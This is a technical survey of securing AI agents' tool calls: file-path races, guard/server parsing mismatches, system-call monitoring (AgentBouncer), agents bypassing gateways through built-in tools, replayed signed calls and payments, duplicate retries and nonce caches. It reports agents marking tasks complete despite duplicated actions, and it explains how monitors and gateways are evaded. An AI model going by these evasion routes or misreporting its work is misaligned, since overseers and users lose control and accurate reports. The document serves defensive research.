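None of this stops `../payroll.txt`. The tool server could resolve the path, check that the result lies inside `/srv/docs` and then open the file, but the file system can change between the check and the opening:

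| Moment | Tool server | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves `/srv/docs/latest.txt` and finds an ordinary file | |
| 2 | | Replaces the file with a link to `/srv/payroll.txt` |
| 3 | Opens `/srv/docs/latest.txt` and gets the payroll file | |

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The server uses the path twice, and nothing guarantees that it leads to the same file both times. The attacker must be able to change files in the folder, which another tool on the same server may allow. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), a post about the programming language Go, gives the example of a program that unpacks an archive and creates a link stored in it. Neil considers checking the path beforehand good enough if no attacker has access to the file system.

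To close the gap, the server can make the check part of the opening. Linux offers a system call for this named `openat2`:

```
folder = open_folder("/srv/docs")
file = openat2(folder, name, RESOLVE_BENEATH)
if the open fails: refuse
```

The operating system's kernel starts at the open folder and follows the path one part at a time. If any part leads outside the folder, the call fails and the server never gets the file. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* documents two errors a developer should expect. `EXDEV` means the kernel detected an escape. `EAGAIN` means something interfered while the kernel was following a `..`, so it couldn't rule out an escape. The server may then try again.

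`RESOLVE_BENEATH` also rejects some harmless requests. It rejects every absolute path, so a tool like `read_file`, which receives `/srv/reports/march.txt`, would have to use paths relative to the folder. It also rejects links with absolute targets, even when the target is inside the folder. These restrictions seem acceptable in exchange for keeping the tool inside the folder.

The flag doesn't stop a path from crossing a mount point, where an administrator has attached another disk or folder. A separate flag, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, blocks such crossings. An ordinary user can't normally create a mount point, so this gap matters less than links do.

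Not every developer can use this easily. `openat2` requires Linux 5.6 or later, and the usual C library has no ready-made function for it. Go has had a similar feature, `os.Root`, since version 1.24, but according to comments in its source code, races are still possible when a program changes a file's permissions, owner or timestamps. Python's standard library has no equivalent, according to Snyk's *Safe Path Handling*. Neil points out that the file functions in Node.js lack the operations that `os.Root` depends on. The official MCP file server runs on Node.js, so its maintainers would need to add lower-level code to close the gap completely.

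`count_lines` needs one more change, because `wc` opens the file by name after the server has finished checking it. The server can open the file safely and hand `wc` the open file:

```
file = openat2(folder, name, RESOLVE_BENEATH)
run(["wc", options[unit]], input=file)
```

`wc` now receives no text from the caller, so neither a shell metacharacter nor a leading hyphen can affect it. The end-of-options marker is no longer needed. Running the tool server under an account that can't read the payroll file would add protection against mistakes in this code.

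### Forwarding the call that the guard approved

A tool can handle its arguments safely and still run a call that nobody approved. A guard, meaning a gateway or other component that approves or refuses calls, often controls whether an agent may cancel a particular booking. In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz reported that a guard and a tool server can read the same JSON differently, so the guard may approve and log one call while the server runs another.

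Their repair, the shared parse, works like this when the guard and the tool server are separate programs:

1. The guard parses the original message once. If the operator has marked an argument as containing JSON text of its own, the guard parses that too.
2. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema, at every level of nesting, and fills in any default values.
3. It approves or refuses the resulting call.
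4. It writes an approved call out again in a canonical form, which has only one way of writing each value, and forwards this version instead of the original.
5. It seals the call together with a unique identifier, using a key that it shares with the tool server.
6. The tool server checks the seal before parsing anything, runs the call only under that identifier, and seals the result in the same way.

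If someone between the two programs changes the call or attaches its result to another call, the seal no longer matches. When the guard and the tool share one process, the guard can simply pass the parsed object to the tool.

The researchers tested several defences on 7,412 crafted inputs:

| Defence | Inputs that ran the attacker's action |
|---|---|
| None | 361 |
| Strict validation against the schema | 352 |
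| Guard parses once but forwards the original message | 361 |
| Shared parse | 0 |

The third row describes an ordinary inspecting gateway, which did no better on these inputs than no defence. The shared parse also let no attacks through with five other combinations of guard and tool server, and it blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls. All parts of the shared parse are necessary. When the researchers stopped removing undeclared fields, 48 inputs succeeded, and when they stopped parsing JSON text inside arguments, up to 148 did.

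Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz designed both the inputs and the repair, so a score of zero could partly reflect which inputs they thought to try. But the result probably holds more widely, because the tool server never sees the original message and so cannot interpret it differently.

The shared parse doesn't check types, so a number may still arrive where the tool requires text. No schema the researchers saw marks which arguments contain JSON, so the operator has to identify them. Anyone who holds the key can seal a harmful call, and an attacker can resend a sealed call unchanged within its time window unless the tool server records the nonces it has accepted. Removing unapproved fields can also break a legitimate tool if its developer adds a required field before the operator has approved it.

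### Deciding while the tool runs

An operator may have to run a tool without trusting its code. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a defence from November that examines system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. By the time a program makes these calls, the shell has expanded any variables and file name patterns, which a gateway can't do in advance.

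In one test of AgentBouncer, a tool named `validate_patch` checks a proposed code change, as described, but also tries to delete a system file that holds group passwords. At a gateway, this would look like a harmless call with a path to the code change. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and allowed everything else, and the agent finished its task.

The kernel pauses each relevant system call until AgentBouncer decides. AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then checks 60 rules that allow routine actions, such as loading shared program libraries. Then it checks whether an earlier decision covers the whole folder. A language model decides the remaining cases. It receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's explanation and the requested access, and judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. It refuses any access it judges unsafe, and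 the less necessary an access seems, the more confident the model must be that it is safe.

An average task involved 28,167 decisions, and the model made 7.8 of them. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every decision to the model would have taken about 25 hours and $13 per task. Web requests go through a proxy that shows the model the full address and the data the tool wants to send, because a software download and data theft can look the same at the system-call level.

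The researchers combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them: instructions injected into the task, a malicious tool, a harmful script already on the machine, and a harmful script in the project's code. That gave 340 attacks, each during a real bug-fixing task. They measured useful work separately, on 85 tasks with no attack:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Harmless tool calls that failed |
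|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules on the text of calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model judges each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel: a model judges events after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

The gain in completed tasks over an unprotected agent is about one task in 85, which is probably not meaningful. In the last row, fixed rules strict enough to stop every attack also stopped the agent from saving its changes. AgentSpec, the defense most like pattern screening, blocked most injected commands, but 89% of attacks that used malicious tools still succeeded because the calls to those tools contained nothing suspicious.

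AgentBouncer refused something during 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but most of the tools kept running. For example, a command that lists files shows a user's number if it can't look up the name. The defence raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the average model cost by $0.0036, or 38%. That seems acceptable for an agent that works unattended, though a person waiting for each answer would notice the delay.

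Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The model is also told which file a tool writes to, but not what the tool writes. In one kind of attack, where the harm was entirely in the written text, 5 of 20 attempts succeeded. AgentBouncer allows all connections within the agent's own environment, so a harmful query to a database running there would apparently go through without review.

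### Closing the ways around a gateway

Many agents come with built-in tools for running commands, opening files and fetching web pages. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent frameworks to an external gateway but left such tools enabled. The model then performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool, without going through the gateway. The aiAuthZ gateway, which decides what each user's agent may do, therefore includes three measures against being bypassed.

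The weakest is a configuration check, a small program that reads the agent framework's settings and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with those behind the gateway. In a test of two configurations, it correctly passed the safe one and failed the unsafe one. But it only reports problems, and someone can re-enable a tool after the check. Kodathala recommends running it with every software update rather than once at installation.

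A restricted network gives stronger protection. The operator puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, and gives it no access to the host machine's files. A built-in tool can still run and damage whatever is in the agent's own environment, such as unsaved work, but it can't reach the company's other systems directly. If the agent uses a hosted model, the operator also has to provide a route to that model, which an attacker might be able to use to send data out.

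Kodathala considers the credential broker the strongest of the three. The gateway stores all passwords and access keys, and the agent has only their names. A call might refer to `payments_key`, and the gateway inserts the real key after approving the call. A built-in tool that contacts the payment service directly has no key to present. The broker can't protect resources that need no credential, such as a local file or an open internal service, and an attacker who takes over the gateway gets every key.

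All three measures depend on the operator setting them up correctly. The paper's attack experiments mostly test aiAuthZ's rules about users and arguments, so they provide little evidence of how well these measures would resist a determined attacker.

### Harm that the tool is meant to be able to do

Even a `delete_file` tool with no bugs will delete the March report if hidden text leads an agent to request it. A valid seal confirms only that the guard approved the call, and with the credential broker, the gateway would supply the key.

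A developer can make such a tool less dangerous by narrowing what it does, for example by having it move files to an archive from which a person can restore them. An operator can also restrict the values passed to the tool. In a test with simulated bank accounts, Kodathala allowed payments only to known recipients, and aiAuthZ blocked all seven calls that two models made on an attacker's behalf. The rule also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Neither model would have completed an attack without the gateway, so in this test the rule only reduced useful work. The rule still seems worthwhile for real payments, since a person can approve a new recipient once and a stolen payment may be unrecoverable.

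### Servers that the operator can't change

The repairs in a tool's code help only if someone makes them. An operator who uses another company's tool server has fewer options, and how many depends mainly on where the server runs:

| Measure | Operator's own code | Another company's code on the operator's machine | Another company's remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the handler | Yes | Only by maintaining a changed copy | No |
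| Forward calls in canonical form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check a seal | Yes | With an added program in front of the server | Only if the provider supports it |
| Decide on system calls | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit outgoing connections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit the credential's permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the provider offers limited credentials |

Limiting a server's outgoing connections helps because a tool-call argument can make it contact the wrong address. Before Microsoft fixed a flaw in March 2026, an attacker could give the Azure MCP Server a web address in place of a resource's identifier, and the server would send its access token there. A list of permitted destinations would have stopped the token from reaching an outside address. InfoQ's example of such a list still allows secure web connections to an internal range of almost 17 million addresses, so an operator who copies it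 should replace the range with the few services the tool needs.

The operator can't see what a remote service does with an argument, so the credential is the main limit on the damage. A calendar service that only has to find free times can work with a read-only credential, which wouldn't let it delete an appointment, however hostile the argument. Some providers offer only full-access credentials, and the operator then has to decide whether the tool is worth the risk.

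## How does a tool call come to be executed twice?

Even a well-written tool can do damage by executing a call with harmless arguments twice, for example by sending a payment twice. This can happen when an attacker copies a valid call and sends it again, which is a replay attack. It can also happen without an attacker, when client software resends a call because the response never arrived or when the model plans the same action again.

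### Copying a valid call

Calls to remote tool servers normally travel over TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses. The two ends of a TLS connection agree on new keys when it opens, and they number everything they send. An outsider on the network can record the encrypted bytes but can't make use of them. The original connection rejects a number that has already gone by, and a new connection has different keys. (TLS 1.3 has an optional mode for sending data early that lacks this protection, so a server shouldn't accept payments through it.)

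These protections don't stop an attacker who controls a proxy or gateway that decrypts the message. The attacker can forward the call twice, and both copies reach the server properly encrypted.

Logs are another source of copies. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a user's signed approval lets an agent pay while the user is away. An attacker who can read debug logs may find an approval there and submit it before it expires. Many log entries don't let a reader make calls as the agent because they omit its access token, but a signed approval carries its own authority, so a gateway that logs one in full is storing a usable copy.

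A signature doesn't stop an attacker from resending a copied message. The signer's software computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks that the signature fits the message, so an exact copy also passes. A valid signature shows who approved the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether someone has already used it. An expiry time limits how long a copy works, though an attacker may need only a second to resend it.

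*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports this problem in x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services by attaching a signed payment to a request. In a live test, one payment obtained the service 248 times. The signed payment includes a nonce, a value meant to be used once, but the nonce doesn't prevent reuse unless the server records which nonces it has accepted. A dishonest customer can carry out this attack by resending their own payment, without intercepting anything.

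### Using an approval somewhere else

An attacker can also present a copied approval to a different receiver. Suppose a user approves a payment of 200 to a shoe shop, and a second shop that uses the same payment processor gets a copy of the approval. The second shop submits it to claim the 200 for itself. The signature is still valid because nobody has altered the approval. If the processor checks only the signature and the expiry time, it pays the wrong shop.

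A record of used approvals may not catch this. If the second shop submits the approval first, the processor has no earlier use on record, and it may then refuse the shoe shop's legitimate request as a repeat. The processor has to compare the shop named in the approval with the shop asking for the money. According to Lan and colleagues, AP2 mentions this matching as a risk to consider but doesn't require it, and in their simulations a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped no attacks.

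Some approvals don't contain enough information for such a comparison. In the model of x402 that Li and colleagues use, the signed payment includes the payer and the amount but not the item being bought. A customer could use a payment for one article to obtain another at the same price. Similarly, if a person approves deleting `/srv/reports/march.txt` on a test server and the approval doesn't name the server, an attacker could use it to delete the real report on another server.

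### Sending again after a lost response

Most repeated calls probably have nothing to do with attackers. Suppose an agent transfers 200 from an account that holds 1,000:

| Time | Event | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The client sends the transfer with the `id` 7 | 1,000 |
| 1 s | The tool server makes the transfer | 800 |
| 2 s | The connection breaks before the response arrives | 800 |
| 3 s | The client sends the transfer again with the `id` 8 | 800 |
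| 4 s | The tool server makes a second transfer | 600 |
| 5 s | The client receives a message that the transfer succeeded | 600 |

The user asked for one transfer and gets one confirmation, so nothing looks wrong until someone checks the balance.

At 3 seconds, the client can't tell what happened to its first call. The server may never have received it, may still be working on it, or may have finished. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out the consequences of each possibility. For the transfer, they are:

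| First call | Transfers if the client sends again | Transfers if it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Never ran | 1 | 0 |
| Still running | 2 | 1 |
| Finished, but the response was lost | 2 | 1 |

Neither retrying nor giving up is right in every case. A client can easily ensure that an action happens at most once, by never retrying, or at least once, by retrying until it gets a response. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make all responses idempotent* (2022) notes that ensuring it happens exactly once is hard.

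### Checking before trying again

The natural precaution is to check the account before resending. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works, using nine models and simulated services for tasks such as billing and email. The models had instructions to perform each action exactly once. When an action had succeeded and only the response was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked first. When the first request was still in progress, the same six models repeated the action in 56% of cases. The check found nothing, so they sent the request again, and both requests took effect.

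Li also proves that checking can't solve this problem completely. Suppose a client's rule always makes it resend within ten minutes if the first call never ran. If the first call is merely slow and runs after eleven minutes, every check before then gives the same result as if it had never run. The client therefore resends, and the action happens twice. A longer wait can't rule out duplicates unless the server guarantees a maximum delay, because the first call could take even longer.

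In Li's tests, waiting worked well when delays were short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of the tasks right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised the success rate only to 84%.

Many client libraries retry automatically, so models often can't check first. When Li added such retries, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The software had already repeated the action by the time the model received a response.

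A call that the client sent only once can also arrive twice, because some delivery systems resend a message if they aren't sure it arrived. The strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74% of these cases, since no error appeared to prompt a check.

Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed.

### The July 2026 rule for lost responses

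Under earlier versions of MCP, a client could sometimes recover a lost response without repeating the call. A server could send its response as a resumable stream, a series of messages that each carried an identifier. After a break, the client reconnected and gave the last identifier it had received, and the server sent the rest. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), the server was also supposed to keep working after a disconnection rather than treat it as a cancellation. In the timeline above, the client could have collected the response to call 7 instead of sending call 8. But resumable streams were optional, and not every server offered them.

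The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed resumable response streams. If a stream breaks, the request is now lost, and the client must reissue it as a new request with a new `id`. Hefner and Roth (2025) explain in *Make MCP Stateless* that resuming a stream would require the server to remember each request after the connection failed, which conflicts with the aim of making every request self-contained.

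The server must now treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. This may prevent some duplicates, because a slow transfer can stop before any money moves, but it doesn't help if the transfer has already gone through.

The rule probably means that a client can't resume a request after losing the response, so it has to send a new one if it tries again. Read literally, the rule obliges a client to repeat every payment whose response it loses. Before repeating a payment, the client should find out whether the original went through, or ask the user.

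For work that must survive a dropped connection, Hefner and Roth direct developers to a feature called tasks. The server returns an identifier for the task, and the client uses it to ask for the result later. If the connection breaks before the identifier reaches the client, the client can't look the task up, because the same revision removed the operation for listing tasks.

The new `id` also makes the repeat harder for the server to detect. Even if the server has a record of call 7, nothing in the standard message links call 8 to it unless the developer adds an identifier that stays the same across retries (an idempotency key). The Agentic AI Foundation describes a design for running MCP tools on Amazon's cloud that handles lost responses by keeping a record of earlier requests, and points out that the protocol doesn't require such a record.

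### Planning the same action again

A language model chooses its next step from the text it currently has, so it may repeat a completed step if that text no longer includes a record of the step. This can happen when the agent framework replaces the history of a long task with a summary to save space, or when an operator restores an agent from an earlier saved state.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested summaries on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped the agent partway, replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long, and let it continue, allowing no more steps than the original run had needed. On average, it completed only 56.7% of the tasks. Among the failed runs, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had left out something critical. This is a correlation within failed runs, so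 it doesn't show how often agents repeat work in general.

Agents also repeat actions they still remember. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that some data-analysis agents repeated actions mostly to check results they still had, while others did so mostly to recover information that a memory rewrite had dropped. GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks of eleven or more. If an agent only reads data, these repeats waste time and money but don't change anything.

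Repeating a failed call is also usually harmless, and small models do it often. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), 31% of one agent's failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same run. Repeating a call is dangerous when the server wrongly reports an error after carrying out the action. Li included such cases, and the strongest models repeated the action in 8% of them, while two weaker ones did so in 47%.

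Sometimes the user wants an action repeated. Someone who sends a friend 200 on Monday may ask the agent to send another 200 on Tuesday, and the two calls can have identical arguments.

### What the receiver gets

In each case, the second call can be valid in every respect:

| Source | `id` | Arguments | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker resends a stored message | Usually the same | Same | Whenever the attacker chooses |
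| Client retries under the July 2026 rule | New | Same | Usually within seconds or minutes |
| Delivery system sends a message twice | Same | Same | Usually soon after the first |
| Model plans the action again | New | Same or reworded | At any later point in the task |

The `id` doesn't reliably identify the source. An attacker who has the agent's access token can write a new `id` into the copied message unless a signature covers the `id`, and the copy then looks like an ordinary retry. A repeated action from the planner can be the hardest to recognise because even the arguments can differ, as when the model writes "March rent" in the payment note the first time and "Rent for March" the second.

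### Actions that are safe to repeat

Whether a second execution matters depends on the action. Suppose an account has a balance of 1,000 and a spending limit of 500:

| Action | After one call | After two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Read the balance | Balance 1,000 | Balance 1,000 |
| Set the limit to 200 | Limit 200 | Limit 200 |
| Add 200 to the balance | Balance 1,200 | Balance 1,400 |

Programmers call the first two actions idempotent, which means that doing them twice leaves the same state as doing them once. Setting the limit to 200 twice still leaves it at 200, but adding 200 twice increases the value by 400. A client that loses a response can therefore resend either of the first two calls without knowing whether the original went through.

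This holds only if nothing else changes between the two calls. Suppose the user sets the limit to 200, loses the card a week later and sets the limit to 0. An attacker who then replays the first call raises the limit back to 200. An automatic retry is unlikely to arrive that late, but an attacker can wait until the limit has been lowered.

To make "add 200" safe to repeat, a developer might have the client read the balance, say 1,000, and then send "set the balance to 1,200". Running that call twice in a row has the same effect as running it once, but it erases any deposit that arrives between the read and the write. It is safer to set the balance to 1,200 only if it is still 1,000. The second copy then normally fails harmlessly, unless the balance has returned to 1,000 in the meantime.

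A tool can be unsafe to repeat even when its name suggests otherwise. If a `set_limit` tool emails the customer after each change, two calls send two emails. In a talk for MCP developers, Munjal lists repeated emails, repeated text messages and duplicate refunds among the consequences of retries. MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, but the label is only a hint. A client that retries because of the label relies on the developer having considered every effect of the tool.

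## How does a bounded deduplication cache detect a replay?

A bounded deduplication cache records the nonces (single-use values) of messages the gateway has already accepted, with limits on how long it keeps each nonce and how many it can hold. The gateway can detect a replay by checking whether an incoming message's nonce is already in the cache.

MCP doesn't define signatures for tool calls, though Sharif has proposed signed MCP messages in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Microsoft's draft gateway specification already describes a complete scheme.

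### Signing and checking a call

The sender and the gateway share a secret key. With a limit on future timestamps added to Microsoft's version, the scheme looks like this:

```
send(payload, sender):
    nonce = new random value
    timestamp = current time
    text = encode(payload, nonce, timestamp, sender)
    signature = HMAC(key, text)
    transmit payload, nonce, timestamp, sender, signature

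receive(message):
    age = current time - timestamp
    if age > window or age < -allowance: refuse
    if nonce is in cache: refuse
    text = encode(payload, nonce, timestamp, sender)
    if HMAC(key, text) differs from signature: refuse
    if not add_if_absent(cache, nonce): refuse
    run the call
```

The HMAC function computes the signature from the key and the text. Microsoft requires a key of at least 32 bytes. The gateway must take the same time to compare the two signatures no matter where they first differ. Otherwise an attacker could measure response times and work out a valid signature piece by piece.

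Suppose an agent signs a payment of 200 at 10:00:00, the window is five minutes, and an attacker gets a copy of the message:

| Time | What arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | The agent's message | The payment runs and the cache stores the nonce |
| 10:02:00 | An exact copy | Refused, because the nonce is in the cache |
| 10:03:00 | A copy with a new nonce | Refused, because the signature doesn't match |
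| 10:06:00 | An exact copy | Refused, because it is too old |
| 10:07:00 | A copy with a new timestamp | Refused, because the signature doesn't match |

The cache has to catch exact copies only until 10:05:00, when the age check takes over.

### Keeping the signed fields apart

The sender has to combine the four fields into one text before signing. If it joins them end to end, two different messages can produce the same text. For example, the payload `pay 20` with the nonce `01` gives `pay 2001`, and so does the payload `pay 2` with the nonce `001`. If the other fields match too, the same signature is valid for both messages. An attacker who copied one message could then send the other, and the cache would treat its nonce as new.

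Microsoft's draft calls for a separator between the fields, but the formula below that instruction joins them without one. With JSON payloads and nonces of a fixed length, moving a character from one field to another would usually produce input the gateway can't read, so the danger may be small. A more likely problem is that two developers read the draft differently and their programs reject each other's signatures.

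Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, a newer release of the toolkit's Rust version, puts colons between the timestamp, the nonce and the payload. This is unambiguous only if the nonce can't contain a colon, so a receiver should check the nonce's format as well. Writing each field's length in front of it works for any content, since `6:pay 20` can't be confused with `5:pay 2`.

The Rust code doesn't sign the sender's name. Signing the name is useful mainly when each agent has its own key, because agents that share a key can sign under each other's names.

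### Recording the nonce only once, and late enough

An attacker without the key can still send messages with invented nonces. If the gateway recorded each nonce before checking the signature, the attacker could fill the cache with worthless entries. The attacker could also copy the nonce from a genuine message in transit and use it in a forgery that reaches the gateway first. The gateway would reject the forgery but record its nonce, and would then refuse the genuine message as a repeat.

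Looking up a nonce before checking the signature is harmless because a lookup changes nothing, and it lets the gateway discard an obvious copy without computing an HMAC. IPsec, a set of protocols for protecting internet traffic, allows the same order. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) permits a quick check for duplicates before the cryptographic check, but the receiver may update its record only after the cryptographic check succeeds.

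The final lookup and the recording have to be one indivisible step. Suppose a gateway does them separately and two copies of a payment arrive almost together:

| Moment | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway finds no such nonce | |
| 2 | | The gateway finds no such nonce |
| 3 | The gateway records the nonce and pays | |
| 4 | | The gateway records the nonce and pays |

Microsoft's draft lists the lookup as the third check and the recording as the fifth, with the signature check between them, and doesn't require the gateway to combine the lookup and recording. A developer who follows the list literally could build this flaw. The Rust code avoids it by checking the signature first, then looking up and recording the nonce under a lock that only one message can hold at a time. Databases offer an equivalent operation, often called "set if absent", which stores a value and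 returns whether it was new.

The gateway also has to record the nonce before it forwards the call. If it waited until a slow payment finished, a copy that arrived in the meantime would pass every check.

### How long to remember a nonce

A time limit on messages lets the gateway delete each nonce once its message is too old to accept. Without that limit, the gateway would have to store every nonce for as long as the key remained in use. At 33 messages a second, that is more than a billion nonces a year.

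Let *W* be the replay window and *A* the allowance for senders whose clocks run ahead of the gateway's. The gateway accepts a message with timestamp *t* at any time from *t* − *A* to *t* + *W*. In the worst case the message arrives at *t* − *A*, and the gateway has to remember its nonce until *t* + *W*. The retention time is therefore

*R* = *W* + *A*

If messages arrive at a rate of *λ* per second, the cache has to hold

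*N* = *λR*

nonces. With a five-minute window and a one-minute allowance, a nonce may have to stay in the cache for six minutes. A gateway that calculates each nonce's expiry from the message's own timestamp, as *t* + *W*, can delete most of them after about five, because most clocks are roughly right.

Microsoft's draft leaves *A* unlimited because it refuses messages that are too old but not those dated in the future. Suppose an agent whose clock is an hour fast signs a payment at 10:00 and dates it 11:00. The gateway would accept that message until 11:05, but the draft's clean-up rule would allow it to delete the nonce soon after 10:05, so a copy sent at 10:30 could succeed. An attacker without the key can't change the timestamp, because the signature covers it, but can exploit an agent whose clock is already fast.

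The payment verifier by Lan and colleagues has the same gap, because its algorithm also checks only whether an approval is too old and keeps the nonce for exactly one window after use. They suggest tolerating clock differences of about five seconds, which would require the verifier to keep nonces longer.

Microsoft's Rust code rejects messages with timestamps too far in the past or the future. Its tests set the tolerance to 60 seconds and keep nonces for 120 seconds after arrival, which is one second too short. If a message first arrives a full 60 seconds before its timestamp, the code deletes the nonce during the last second in which it would still accept the message, because it counts in whole seconds. The code also doesn't check the retention time against the tolerance, so an operator could choose a retention time that is much too short.

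### Microsoft's limit of 10,000 nonces

By default, Microsoft's draft sets a window of five minutes and a maximum of 10,000 nonces. If all clocks agree, the cache can handle

10,000 / 300 ≈ 33 messages a second

At the toolkit's default rate limit, one agent can make 100 calls in five minutes, so 100 agents working at the limit fill the cache exactly. If the operator allows clocks to run a minute fast, the cache is large enough for only 83 such agents in the worst case.

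The calculation assumes that the gateway applies the rate limit before it records a nonce. The draft doesn't specify whether signature verification comes before or after the rate limit. If it comes before, every correctly signed call takes up a cache entry, even if the rate limiter then refuses it, so one agent stuck in a loop could fill the cache by itself.

Regular clean-ups run every ten minutes by default, twice the length of the window. Just before a clean-up, the cache can hold 15 minutes of nonces, because the previous clean-up had to keep the last five minutes' worth and another ten minutes' worth have arrived since. With that much build-up, about 33 busy agents are enough to reach the limit. The draft recommends an immediate clean-up when this happens, which would remove the expired nonces and free space for a while. With 100 busy agents, the cache would stay at its limit and the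 gateway might run a clean-up for almost every message.

For each accepted message, the Rust code scans the whole cache twice for expired nonces. This hardly matters with 10,000 entries, but with 600,000 entries and 10,000 messages a second, it would mean 12 billion checks a second. With a queue ordered by expiry time, the gateway would only have to check the front.

Other designs have more room. docs.rs' *execution nonce.rs* documents a nonce that belongs to one specific tool call:

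| Design | Nonces | Retention | Messages a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's draft | 10,000 | 300 s | 33 |
| The single-call nonce | 16,384 | 30 s | 546 |

Most of the difference comes from the shorter lifetime. But a 30-second window would reject calls from a computer whose clock is a minute slow, so it suits systems where the gateway's side issues the nonces or keeps all the clocks synchronised.

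### When the cache is full

Cleanup removes only expired nonces. If all 10,000 nonces in the cache are still within the window, the gateway has to let the cache grow, refuse new calls or delete a nonce it still needs to detect a replay. Microsoft's draft doesn't specify which. Its Rust code has no size limit, so the cache grows.

Suppose a compromised agent with a valid key sends 1,000 signed calls a second to a gateway with Microsoft's default limits, and no rate limit stops the calls before the gateway records them:

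| Choice | What the flood does |
|---|---|
| Grow | The cache reaches 300,000 nonces |
| Refuse new calls | The cache fills in ten seconds, and most calls from other agents fail |
| Forget the oldest nonce | The gateway remembers each nonce for about ten seconds, so an older call can run again |

Letting the cache grow past a limit of 10,000 nonces would use little of a modern server's memory. In tests by Lan and colleagues, each nonce took about 120 bytes, so 300,000 would take 36 MB. A much larger flood could still exhaust the server's memory, so the cache needs some upper limit.

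Refusing new calls when the cache is full protects against replay, but it lets an attacker stop everyone's work by filling the cache. Dropping old nonces keeps the system running, but nothing visibly goes wrong until someone replays a call. The cache can also fill without an attack. If 200 agents work at the default rate limit, a cache of 10,000 nonces holds only the last 150 seconds of calls, and a copied payment older than that could go through again until the window ends.

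GitLab's *GHSA-v2jf-442r-6mjh* (2026) describes this flaw in nebula-mesh, a program whose server answers signed update requests from many machines. The server's cache held 65,536 nonces, with a five-minute window. According to the full advisory, *GHSA v2jf 442r 6mjh*, an attacker who controlled one machine could send enough requests, about 220 a second, to push another machine's nonce out of the cache, and then replay that machine's request. The response could contain a token for enrolling a machine in the network. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.3.4.

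The advisory suggested keeping nonces in a database for the whole window, or giving each machine its own share of the cache. Separate shares would work well for agents too, because an agent that floods its share can push out only the nonces from its own calls. A compromised agent with a valid key could sign those calls again anyway. Each agent needs its own key, or an attacker could fill another agent's share by putting that agent's name in the sender field.

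For tools that move money or delete things, the safest cache is probably one that is many times larger than normal traffic requires, gives each agent a separate share, and refuses an agent's calls when that agent's share is full. For tools that only read public data, the cache could reasonably discard old nonces instead.

### How earlier protocols remember messages

Kerberos, a system for logging in to network services, had a replay cache long before AI agents existed. A client proves its identity by sending an authenticator, an encrypted message that contains the time. According to *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005), the server rejects an authenticator if its time differs from the server's clock by more than a set limit, such as five minutes. The server also records the client's name, the server's name and the time to the microsecond from each authenticator it has seen.

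The timestamp serves as a nonce here, so two legitimate requests from a client with a coarse clock can look like a replay. Neuman recommends adding a microsecond when the clock gives the same time twice. *Replay cache*, in MIT's Kerberos documentation, explains why the cache is needed, using the example of a request to delete the first message in a mailbox. If an attacker replays that request, the server may delete another message that has since become the first.

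If a Kerberos server loses its cache, Neuman requires it to refuse every request until the permitted clock difference has passed. If that limit is five minutes, the wait protects against replayed authenticators from clients whose clocks were right or slow. An authenticator from a client whose clock was five minutes fast could stay valid for ten minutes, so a careful server would wait ten minutes.

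IPsec uses much less memory because the sender numbers its packets. The receiver stores the highest number it has verified and records which numbers have arrived in a window ending at that number. The window covers 64 numbers by default. If the highest is 1,000, the receiver accepts a packet numbered from 937 to 1,000 only if it hasn't already received that number, and it rejects anything lower. A packet numbered above 1,000 moves the window forward once it passes the integrity check.

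For 100 agents, a gateway could store this in about 1.6 KB, compared with roughly 1.2 MB for 10,000 nonces. However, each agent would need a single counter, which would be difficult for an agent that runs as several parallel processes. Kent defines no replay protection for the similar case of several senders sharing a connection. The gateway would also reject any call more than 63 places behind the newest one, however recent it was.

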